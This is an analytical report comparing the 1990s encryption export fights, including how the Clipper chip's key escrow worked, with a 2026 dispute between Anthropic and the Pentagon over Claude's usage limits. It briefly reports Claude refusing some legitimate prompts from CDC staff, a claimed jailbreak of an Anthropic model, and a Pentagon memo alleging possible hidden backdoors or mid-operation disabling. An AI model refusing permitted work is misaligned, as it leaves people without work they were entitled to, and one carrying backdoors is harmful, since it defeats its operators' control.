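# What U.S. encryption policy conflicts predict about federal governance of AI companies with safety restrictions

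## Background: encryption, frontier AI and the two disputes

Between 1984 and 2000, U.S. officials argued with one another, and with much of the computer industry, over strong encryption, which scrambles data so that nobody without the key, including governments, can unscramble it in practice. Intelligence and police officials wanted to slow its spread, while officials whose job was to help American companies sell wanted to open the market. Veterans of the fight call it the Crypto Wars. It effectively ended in January 2000, when the Commerce Department let companies ship strong encryption to most of the world.

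A second dispute began in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude, and the Department of Defense moved to exclude the company from its systems and contracts. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025; "Pentagon" covers both names.) Federal agencies have taken conflicting approaches to Anthropic, and two federal courts have ruled in opposite directions. This report is about what the encryption dispute, which ended in 2000, can tell us about this one, which is still in court in December 2026.

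### How encryption works, and who needed it

Encryption uses a key, a secret string of ones and zeros, to turn a readable message into gibberish. Anyone with the right key can recover the message. The scrambling method, called a cipher, is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key.

An attacker who lacks the key and can find no flaw in the cipher has to try keys one after another. Each bit added to the key's length doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the time needed to try them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key about 72,000 trillion, and a 128-bit key about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that tried roughly 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes about 12 seconds and trying every 56-bit key takes a little over nine days, while trying every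 128-bit key would take around 10²⁰ years. When officials and companies argued over key lengths in the 1990s, they were therefore arguing about whether anyone could break the encryption.

Banks wanted this protection from the 1960s on, when they began to move large sums by wire. By the mid-1990s online shops needed it for credit card numbers, and Netscape built encryption into its leading web browser. But encryption also protects criminals from wiretaps, which copy a signal on its way from one person to another. If the sender has encrypted the signal, the police get gibberish.

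Netscape responded to the export rules of the time by shipping two browsers, a U.S. edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with an effective key length of 40 bits. Getting the U.S. edition was inconvenient enough that most people, including Americans, ended up with the weaker one.

### Export controls and the agencies of the 1990s

The rule that pushed Netscape into this was an export control, which forbids sending certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons without a government license. A license covers a particular export or kind of export, and officials can refuse it or attach conditions. The State Department controlled arms through its Munitions List, and the Commerce Department controlled goods with both civil and military uses through its Commerce Control List. Encryption went onto the Munitions List in the 1950s, when nearly all its buyers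 were governments and armies, and commercial encryption stayed there until 1996.

Five agencies did most of the arguing. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, breaks foreign codes and protects U.S. secrets. Its officials wanted foreign targets to keep using codes the agency could read, which in practice meant limiting American companies to short keys in products they sold abroad. The FBI wanted its agents to still be able to understand what they heard on court-ordered wiretaps, so it cared about encryption sold inside the United States, which export rules did not cover.

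The State Department licensed arms exports and relied heavily on the NSA's technical advice on encryption applications. The Commerce Department promoted American business, and software companies complained to it about lost foreign sales. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, writes technical standards for civilian federal agencies, and private firms often adopt them. In 1977, NIST's predecessor issued the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with a 56-bit key. IBM had planned a longer key, and the NSA had lobbied for 48 bits. NIST wanted standards that civilian users would trust, and it depended on the NSA for much of the expertise to write them.

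The main events ran as follows.

- **September 1984:** President Reagan signs a directive that gives the NSA a role in securing sensitive but unclassified government data.
- **January 1988:** Reagan signs the Computer Security Act, which gives NIST, then still the National Bureau of Standards, charge of security standards for civilian federal computers.
- **June 1991:** Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, releases PGP, free software for strong encryption, and copies spread abroad over the internet.
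- **1992:** The NSA and a software trade association agree on quick export approval for 40-bit products.
- **April 1993:** The White House announces the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip with key escrow, a design in which a third party holds a copy of the key for the government to obtain with legal authority.
- **February 1995:** Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, sues the State Department over its control of encryption source code.
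- **November 1996:** President Clinton moves commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List, and companies that promise to build in key recovery, a relative of escrow, may export 56-bit products.
- **September 1998:** The White House drops that condition for 56-bit products.
- **May 1999:** A federal appeals panel sides with Bernstein, though the court later withdraws the opinion to rehear the case.
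- **September 1999:** The White House announces that it will lift most limits on key length.
- **January 2000:** Commerce publishes the rules that put the announcement into effect.

### What a frontier AI company sells

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. Its main products are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then answer requests written in ordinary language. These models can also carry out tasks. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Claude, Anthropic's model, can do so without a user directing each step. In war, those tasks could include picking out a target and launching a strike.

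Customers pay by subscription or by the amount of text they send and receive. The model's trained parameters, the billions of numbers that make it work, usually stay on computers that the company or a cloud provider runs. Some developers instead publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model, which is then called open-weight.

The government is also a customer. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025 and accepted the company's usage restrictions at the time, according to Rosen's commentary for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The Pentagon came to use Claude for classified work.

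A safety restriction is a limit that a company places on what its model will do or on what customers may do with it. A company can train the model to refuse certain requests, put filters around it, or write the limit into its usage policy, the contract terms that list forbidden uses. Anthropic builds some limits into the model itself. According to the D.C. Circuit, for example, it has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The two limits at the center of the dispute are contract terms that forbid customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

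### The agencies of 2026

The Pentagon is involved in this dispute mainly as a buyer. In January 2026, an AI strategy memorandum directed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into its contracts within 180 days. Rosen sees the memorandum as part of a wider push to get ahead of China in military AI, even where safeguards are incomplete. Pentagon officials did not single out Anthropic at first. They wanted four of the big AI developers to accept the same term, use for "all lawful purposes", including weapons work, intelligence gathering and combat, as Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

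The NSA is still part of the Pentagon and still has its two old jobs. It gained another in June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order creates a category of "covered frontier models", models whose advanced cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order gave the first steps, due within 60 days, to the Secretary of the Treasury and the directors of the NSA and of CISA, the civilian agency that defends federal networks and critical infrastructure.

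Treasury's prominence is new. In the 1990s it had a small role as one of the two agencies that were to keep copies of Clipper keys. Under the June order it also leads a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate on finding and patching software flaws.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Commerce also administers the export controls that matter for AI. These rules can treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. For a model accessed over the internet, this concept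 covers a company's own foreign-national employees and any internal tool that passes their requests to the model, as Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The White House has acted in both directions. In February the president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. At the start of the June order, the administration declared that it would not "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

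### What a supply chain risk designation is

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The laws behind these designations guard against tampering, such as a hidden back door in a router or software that sends data to a foreign intelligence service. Until 2026, the government had typically reserved the label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (2026).

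Two statutes matter in Anthropic's case. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) applies to the Pentagon, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713), covers agencies more widely. According to the D.C. Circuit, before an agency excludes a supplier under FASCSA, the head of the agency must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, normally beforehand, though it may delay both when an urgent national security interest requires it to act at once. It can then refuse to contract with the supplier and bar its other contractors from using the supplier on the agency's work.

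FASCSA defines the risk broadly, as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate the product at any stage from design to retirement, "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. A supplier that objects has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may hear the challenge. Anthropic contested the Section 3252 designation separately, in a federal district court in California, so two cases have run at the same time.

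*A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) covers the events of the spring, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* tracks the Washington case. Two of the March dates come from a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

- **January:** The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum orders the "any lawful use" clause into its contracts.
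- **24 February:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept unrestricted lawful use.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refuses.
- **27 February:** Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then announces the designation.
- **3 March:** Hegseth makes the formal determination; Anthropic receives notice the next day.
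- **6 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sues in California and petitions the D.C. Circuit.
- **26 March:** Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks both the government-wide ban and the designation.
- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the FASCSA designation while it hears the case.
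- **2 June:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **12 June:** Anthropic disables its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after a Commerce directive bars foreign nationals from them, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes.
- **30 June:** Commerce ends the directive, by the dating in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.
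- **28 August:** Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports the California court's ruling against the Pentagon.
- **11 September:** The Pentagon is close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic, with October as the target, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
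- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit upholds the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.
- **20 November:** The full court has yet to decide on that request when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, weighs its chances.

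## Four views of what the encryption dispute predicts

The Commerce Department's June order prompted many commentators to revisit the encryption dispute of the 1990s, and they drew different lessons from it. Some expect controls on AI models to collapse as the limits on encryption did. Pentagon officials expect to prevail, at least over what the Pentagon itself buys. Others expect a deal in which companies submit to testing and the government eases off. Still others think the encryption dispute is a bad guide, either because the government is now more willing to compel companies or because AI companies, unlike the software companies of the 1990s, asked for controls.

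These forecasts conflict less often than their proponents seem to think. Few proponents give dates, so the deadlines attached to the numbered predictions are not theirs.

### What one old dispute can tell us

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, advise writing down how an old case resembles the present one, and then how it differs, before drawing a lesson from it. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier in New Jersey died of a new strain, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an outbreak that never came.

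Encryption and AI both serve civilians and soldiers, and in both cases security agencies wanted something that American companies did not want to give. But an encryption program was a file that anybody could copy, while Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or a cloud provider controls. The agencies of the 1990s wanted access to everybody's messages, whereas the Pentagon wants two clauses removed from a contract. Software companies opposed export controls, but some AI companies have said the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Much of the disagreement among the four views is about which of these differences matters most.

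The most thorough comparison, Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), predates the AI dispute by seven years. It traces the politics of aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States and finds a rough common pattern. Researchers make the early breakthroughs, often with government money, and then companies take over and sell the results around the world. Eventually a foreign rival or an anxious public alarms the government, which tries to regain influence by restricting what crosses the border and acquiring the commercial versions.

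Leung made three forecasts for AI based on this pattern. The government would turn to export controls, which would work poorly on software. AI companies would split over whether to work with the state on defense. Researchers, who had just forced Google out of a Pentagon drone-imagery project, would lose influence over their employers.

The forecast of a split looks right so far, though not in its details. Leung expected the willing companies to be less visible ones, such as the defense contractors Booz Allen Hamilton and Raytheon. But OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was soon trying to amend a deal he described as "opportunistic and sloppy". Leung had also warned that a method based on common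 patterns cannot foresee exceptions. She thought rivalry with China might let the government marshal AI companies far more successfully than history suggested.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can be used to estimate how far one finished dispute should move a forecast. Suppose some kind of event has an unknown success rate, and before seeing any results you consider every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 1/2 with no trials and 2/3 after one success in one trial. So a person who knows only that the encryption controls gave way should move from even odds to two to one that the next such controls will give way. This modest shift assumes that the two disputes are trials of the same thing, which is what people disagree about.

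A second case can undo that increase. Leung's aerospace chapter describes how the government tightened export controls on satellites against the industry's wishes. If that counts as a case in which controls did not give way, the rule gives (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 1/2 again.

Leung's explanation for the difference is more useful than the arithmetic. Aerospace companies depended on government contracts, which gave officials leverage over them. Encryption companies earned only a minor share of their revenue from the government, so they could fight it without putting most of their revenue at risk.

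### View 1: controls give way to markets and foreign supply

Writers who bring up encryption often argue that controls on AI models won't last. Michael Aaron Cody, an independent theorist, wrote in Foreign Policy In Focus in July 2026 that "you cannot embargo math that's already out." He recalls the criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann over PGP and the failure of the Clipper chip, and says that officials took commercial encryption off the Munitions List because nobody could contain published mathematics. He thinks the June order repeated the mistake, because a trained model is a file that can cross a border in seconds and other models could already do much of what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did.

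Cody's main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had tested that model on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had succeeded more often, but Cody argues that an attacker locked out of one model could use the other.

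Cody accepts that controls on chip-making machines have slowed China down. He says officials can control these machines because they are heavy and few companies make them. Sherman (2026) likewise writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

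Federal law also gives this view some support. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a student note in a Berkeley law journal, reviews the tests in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before controlling an emerging technology, regulators must consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect development at home, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that agencies had imposed few of them for that reason. But she also finds that courts uphold the government's export decisions, so a company may not be able to rely on judges to enforce those tests.

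William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Clinton, has the most direct experience of the people cited here. "We have seen this movie before," he writes in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, and he lists encryption alongside night vision equipment, communications satellites and semiconductors. Overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch to substitutes and other countries to develop them. But Reinsch doesn't conclude that the government should abandon controls. He faults those who would export everything for ignoring how much will end up in China and Russia, and he thinks leaks do more harm now that the United States has a capable rival close behind.

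The comparison is older than the Anthropic dispute. During the Biden administration, the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, cited the encryption limits as a warning against controls on open-source AI, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

That comparison fit better than the one Cody makes. PGP spread because anyone with a copy could pass it on, and open-weight models spread the same way, but Claude does not. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the June order shut off two models worldwide in a single evening, which no official could have done to PGP in 1993.

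Controls on a model like Claude can still fail if customers switch to another company's model. Cody's example is GPT-5.5, but that comes from another American company, to which Commerce could have sent the same letter. Opponents of encryption controls had a stronger argument because they could point to foreign products. Leung cites an industry count from the 1990s that found 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it. Anyone who expects AI controls to fail for the same reason needs a comparable list of foreign models that are good enough for customers to accept.

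The June order lasted 18 days, but nobody earns credit for predicting that afterward. What the view implies for the future is this:

The first prediction is that, through 31 December 2027, no federal order that cuts off foreign users in general from an American AI model will last six months.

The second prediction is that on 31 December 2027, the Commerce Department will have no rule in force that makes customers in allied countries wait for a license before using a commercial American AI model.

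### View 2: the Pentagon will not let a supplier set its terms

Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who serves as its chief technology officer, warned in February that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war*). He also accused Amodei of having a "God complex". Defense Secretary Hegseth called for a "better and more patriotic" service, and according to Chatham House he appeared to threaten to bar the Pentagon's suppliers from any commercial relations with Anthropic.

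There is a serious argument behind the insults. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can ban a kind of weapon, but neither has much control over a private company's usage policy. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will do whatever the law allows, and does not want to discover mid-operation that the supplier interprets a clause differently. If you accept this argument, it hardly matters whether Anthropic's two limits are wise, because the objection is to the company having a say.

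Holders of this view seldom mention encryption, but Michael did in an October interview with the technology news site The Information. According to Stan (2026), *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent for using export controls on AI companies that do not cooperate. That is an odd precedent, given how those limits ended. He said the government had already shown it would act. By his account, officials discovered in June that users could jailbreak an Anthropic model (get around its safeguards), Anthropic refused to pull it back, and within two hours the company was under export controls. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

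It also has little to do with the Pentagon's own purchases, which are this view's real subject. Applied to the 1990s, the view would have to mean roughly that the security agencies lost a fight over what companies sold to other people, and never needed to fight over what the government bought for itself. Leung's history partly supports that reading. From the 1980s, the NSA ran a program in which a company proposed a security product, the agency vetted it, and the two worked together to bring it to market. Companies liked the program because it brought them government customers. The firms that fought over export licenses in the 1990s wanted to sell abroad, and were not asking for a say in how the NSA used what it bought.

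So the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic while controls on foreign sales fail, and Michael and Cody could both be right.

Chatham House replies that companies routinely restrict the use of their technology by country, industry or the user's age, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from somebody else. The Pentagon did so when it signed with OpenAI. This is a good argument against punishing Anthropic, but it doesn't suggest that the Pentagon will take the company back. Michael said in October that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion.

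The view is weaker as a forecast about anything beyond the Pentagon. Anthropic's $200 million contract was tiny compared with the company's value, which Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) put in June at more than $900 billion. By Leung's reasoning, that makes Anthropic look more like an encryption company of the 1990s than like Lockheed Martin. Losing the Pentagon's business would hurt Anthropic but would not by itself force it to change what it offers everyone else. But Hegseth also threatened to cut off suppliers who deal with Anthropic, which depends on companies such as Amazon for its computing. If officials could enforce that threat, they would have the kind of power over Anthropic that they have long had over aerospace companies.

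Prediction 3: On 31 December 2027, the Pentagon will still bar Anthropic's products from its systems, unless Anthropic has dropped both of its limits.

Prediction 4 is that, up to the same date, no publicly known Pentagon contract for a frontier model will let the supplier forbid a lawful use.

Prediction 4 is harder to check, since the public sees little of the contracts for classified work. OpenAI's amended terms are the likeliest exception.

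### View 3: the two sides strike a bargain

The January 2000 rules gave companies their foreign markets but kept some government oversight. Many products first had to pass a one-time technical review, which let the NSA examine them, and many exporters had to report their sales afterward. On this view, disputes over dual-use technology tend to end in this kind of compromise, once each side has learned what it can't have.

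A version of the argument appears in a sponsored post that QA, a training company, placed in 2026 with ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. The post describes how attempts to keep strong encryption inside the United States failed and were replaced by standards, certification schemes and independent testing laboratories. In the post's words, "Trust became evidence-based rather than dependent on vendor claims." Both organizations make money from training and certification, so they probably favor this conclusion, but the history is sound enough. NIST had once adopted a signature standard that the NSA preferred, despite industry's objections. It later held an open contest for a new encryption standard, and in 2001 it adopted the winning cipher, designed by a Belgian team.

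Reinsch expected something similar for the June order. While it was still in force, he wrote that Anthropic would probably add cyber defenses and testing until the government was satisfied. He considered this a poor solution because, in his experience, no technical fix is permanent. As he predicted, Commerce withdrew the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody reports the same agreement but reads the withdrawal as proof that the control was unsustainable. The two explanations are compatible, and it is hard to tell from the outside how much each factor contributed to the withdrawal.

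The June executive order could provide a framework for a wider bargain because it set up a review of powerful models before release, which companies may join or decline. How voluntary the review is remains disputed. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and describes the arrangement as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Critics made a similar point to Fortune (2026), saying that the order avoided a formal licensing system but the policy as a whole looked like licensing without legislation or clear rules.

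Industry detested the 1996 offer of easier encryption exports in return for key recovery, few companies accepted it, and two years later the White House began to back away from it. Under that offer, companies had to change their products in a way that customers, especially foreign ones, would dislike, whereas under the bargain that lasted they had to show officials what they were selling.

That distinction makes forecasts of a similar settlement look too simple. Commerce's dispute with Anthropic was about whether a model was safe to release, which testing can help answer. The Pentagon's dispute is over who decides whether a machine may select and attack a person without a human decision. Testing can't settle that, and a company that has staked its reputation on two limits can't easily compromise on them. The bargain is therefore a plausible forecast for releases and exports but a much weaker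 one for military use.

Even for releases, AI companies lack the kind of published rule that encryption companies had in 2000. ISACA's contributor, who would like the bargain to happen, complains that the safety requirements facing AI companies are "often undefined, unpublished or impossible to prove conclusively", and wonders whether AI will get proper standards before governments decide that the only safe course is to treat the best models as controlled exports.

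The fifth prediction is that by 31 December 2027 the government will publish a rule or standard that specifies in advance which tests an AI company's model must pass to be safe from an export order.

Prediction 6 is that the June 2026 order would end once Anthropic added safeguards and testing. Reinsch made this prediction himself, before the order ended.

### View 4: the comparison misleads

Some writers think the 1990s teach the wrong lesson because the government has changed its methods. *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), published in March by three lawyers at Jones Walker, begins with the Clipper chip and moves on to 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to help it break into a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI bought a tool from someone else and dropped the case. In 2018, Google declined to renew its contract for the drone-imagery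 project after thousands of employees objected. The lawyers think the Pentagon learned from these episodes that voluntary cooperation is unreliable and litigation is slow. In 2026, it threatened a supply chain risk designation and looked to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The lawyers call this a move "from persuasion to compulsion".

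The contrast is too sharp. Clipper was voluntary, but the export controls around it were not. Officials often refused licenses, and Zimmermann spent three years under investigation. The 2016 order to Apple was also compulsory. The target does look new in 2026, because the designation singled out one company, whereas export controls applied to everyone who sold a certain kind of product. Engineers in the old dispute argued that weakening a safeguard for one powerful user weakens it for everybody, and Lee and colleagues also think this argument carries over intact.

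*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, an essay from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, raises a different objection. It argues that Anthropic and its rivals spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for similarly strict controls. If a technology is that dangerous, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a private company does. On this view, officials accepted the companies' premise but rejected the idea that the companies should be the guardians. The essay doesn't discuss encryption, but software companies in the 1990s, by contrast, told Congress that their products were ordinary commercial goods and never compared Netscape to a bomb.

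Shortly before the June order, Amodei published an essay saying that the government should have the power to block a model's release if outside assessment found unacceptable risks in any of four areas, one of them cybersecurity. He also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, a note that the defense analyst Vincent Carchidi wrote three days after the order, suggested that the essay could weaken Anthropic's case if it went to court, since the government had acted on a cybersecurity risk that an Amazon researcher had found. Commerce withdrew the order, so Anthropic never had to test this in court. Michael has made a related complaint, that some AI companies ask the government to stop them so that their rivals do not get there first.

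This seems to me the strongest difference between the disputes, and it is a reason to doubt that the encryption story will repeat itself. The controls of the 1990s faced a united industry. If the industry concedes that the government should be able to block some releases, the argument moves on to who decides and by what procedure, and officials can win a good deal on those questions. Anthropic's supporters can fairly answer that asking for a rule with safeguards does not mean accepting an order without them.

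Takshashila's essay described a negotiated settlement on the Pentagon's terms as more likely than a court fight. It also called both sides' positions somewhat performative, given what the military uses these models for.

It is harder to tell whether the government has changed how it treats AI companies or has only fallen out with Anthropic. Carchidi writes that there is "bad blood" between Anthropic and people in the administration, and advises against reading too much into the June order if that explains it. Unlike a feud, a lasting change should eventually affect other companies, and HSF Kramer noted reports in July that officials were also intervening in the release of OpenAI's latest models.

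Prediction 7 is that by 31 March 2027, about a year after Takshashila's forecast, Anthropic and the Pentagon will have settled and Anthropic will have accepted use for "all lawful purposes".

Prediction 8: By 31 December 2027, the government will have used a compulsory power, such as an export order, a supply chain exclusion or the Defense Production Act, against an American frontier AI company other than Anthropic.

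## What key escrow and AI usage restrictions each do

Several of Anthropic's defenders compare taking the limits off an AI model to building a backdoor, a deliberate way around the security, into a cipher. Lee and colleagues made a version of this argument in March. The entrepreneur Matt Galligan had made a fuller one in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* in late February, as Hegseth's deadline approached. For thirty years, he wrote, governments have asked for a backdoor that only the good guys can use, and cryptographers have answered that nobody can build one. In his view, the Pentagon was now asking Anthropic for the same thing: "'Lawful access' is the crypto version of 'all lawful purposes.'"

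That fits some things the Pentagon could ask for, but it fits what the Pentagon did ask for rather badly because of how the two arrangements work.

### How the Clipper chip worked

The Clipper chip of 1993 is the natural backdoor to compare with AI usage restrictions, because the government announced it and explained most of how it worked. *Key Escrowing Today*, a 1994 article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes it in detail. Both had a stake in the chip, since Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist, had reviewed the design for the government and Smid managed the escrow program at NIST.

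The chip was tamper-resistant. The NSA designed its cipher, Skipjack, which used an 80-bit key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 machine would have needed more than 400,000 years to try every key of that length. The government kept Skipjack secret because anyone who knew the cipher could have built it into a product without the escrow. But it let five outside cryptographers, including Denning, examine the design, and they reported no significant risk of a trapdoor.

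Clipper was strong encryption with a second way to decrypt calls, which the government set up before the chip reached a phone. A contractor programmed the chips in batches, with officers from the two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department, in the room. Each chip got an identification number, its own 80-bit unit key, and a family key that all the chips shared. The programming equipment then turned the unit key into two parts and gave one to each agent, which kept it on a floppy disk in a safe.

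Each part was as long as the whole key. If the key had been cut in half, an agent holding 40 bits would have had only 40 left to guess, which the same machine could have done in seconds. Recovering the key meant comparing the two parts bit by bit and writing a 1 where they differed and a 0 where they matched, so 0110 and 1101 would give 1011. Someone with only one part learns nothing about the key, since the missing part could turn it into any key.

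To make a private call, both people needed a device with a chip in it. AT&T sold one that sat between a phone's handset and its base. When a caller pressed a button, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which the chips used to scramble both voices. Each chip also sent a 128-bit string called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's identification number, a checksum, and the session key encrypted with the chip's unit key. Before sending it, the chip encrypted the whole string with the family key. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that a chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid field from the other end.

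A court-ordered wiretap would then have gone like this:

1. Investigators record the call and run it through a special processor that holds the family key. The processor strips the outer layer off the access field and reads the chip's identification number.
2. The investigators send that number to both escrow agents and certify their legal authority. A government attorney also has to confirm that the wiretap is authorized.
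3. Officers from each agent bring its part of the unit key on a disk and load it into the processor, which joins the parts.
4. The processor uses the unit key to recover the session key, and the session key to unscramble the call.
5. Investigators erase the unit key by the time the court order runs out, and each agent receives confirmation.

The designers hoped eventually to get from step 2 to a readable call within two hours. As of September 1994, the agents had not released any working keys.

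The unit key never changed, so it could decrypt any call made with the chip, including calls recorded before the court order. It also decrypted both sides of a conversation, because both phones used the same session key. Procedures, not the encryption itself, limited investigators to the calls a judge had approved. These procedures included a requirement that two agencies cooperate, rules about erasing keys, and audit records.

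Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the access field was unreliable, so the government could not count on it to open what a chip had encrypted. NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective and that private use of it was strictly voluntary. Blaze also lists other objections from critics, who doubted that criminals would choose encryption the government had announced it could read and asked how anyone would keep the stored keys safe. The argument that Galligan borrows is rooted in this concern about key storage. Because the keys were split between two agencies, a thief would have had to rob both, but could then have listened to everyone who owned a Clipper phone.

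### The limits on Claude

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits on Claude in her August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The version that ordinary customers use has three layers of protection.

Training is the deepest layer. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions. According to the D.C. Circuit, it does so partly through a written constitution of principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The effects of training are in the model's parameters, so they stay with the model wherever it is run. Anthropic also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The last layer is the usage policy.

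Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that has weaker safeguards. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is also looser, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In its February statement, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis and cyber operations among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude. But the policy has always included the two disputed limits.

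Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model, according to Judge Lin's ruling. If an officer had used Claude Gov to search a whole city's phone records, neither the monitor nor the contract would have stopped it, and Anthropic would probably not have found out.

Training might have interfered with government use, though. The D.C. Circuit majority gave weight to Anthropic's encoding of restrictions into Claude, and to occasions when these had stopped government users from doing something. In the best documented case, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, in 2025. The CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. On classified networks the problem seems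 to have been hypothetical. Galligan quotes Gregory Allen of CSIS as saying that Anthropic's safeguards there "have never been triggered".

The court record does not establish whether Claude Gov would refuse the two disputed uses if the Pentagon tried them with no contract clause prohibiting them. A model that has learned to respect individual privacy might refuse some kinds of surveillance even without such a clause. If so, deleting the clauses would not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted, and it could next have requested a different model.

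### The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off

On 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo making the technical case for it. He wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation if the company felt that the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also argued that the model might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden backdoors.

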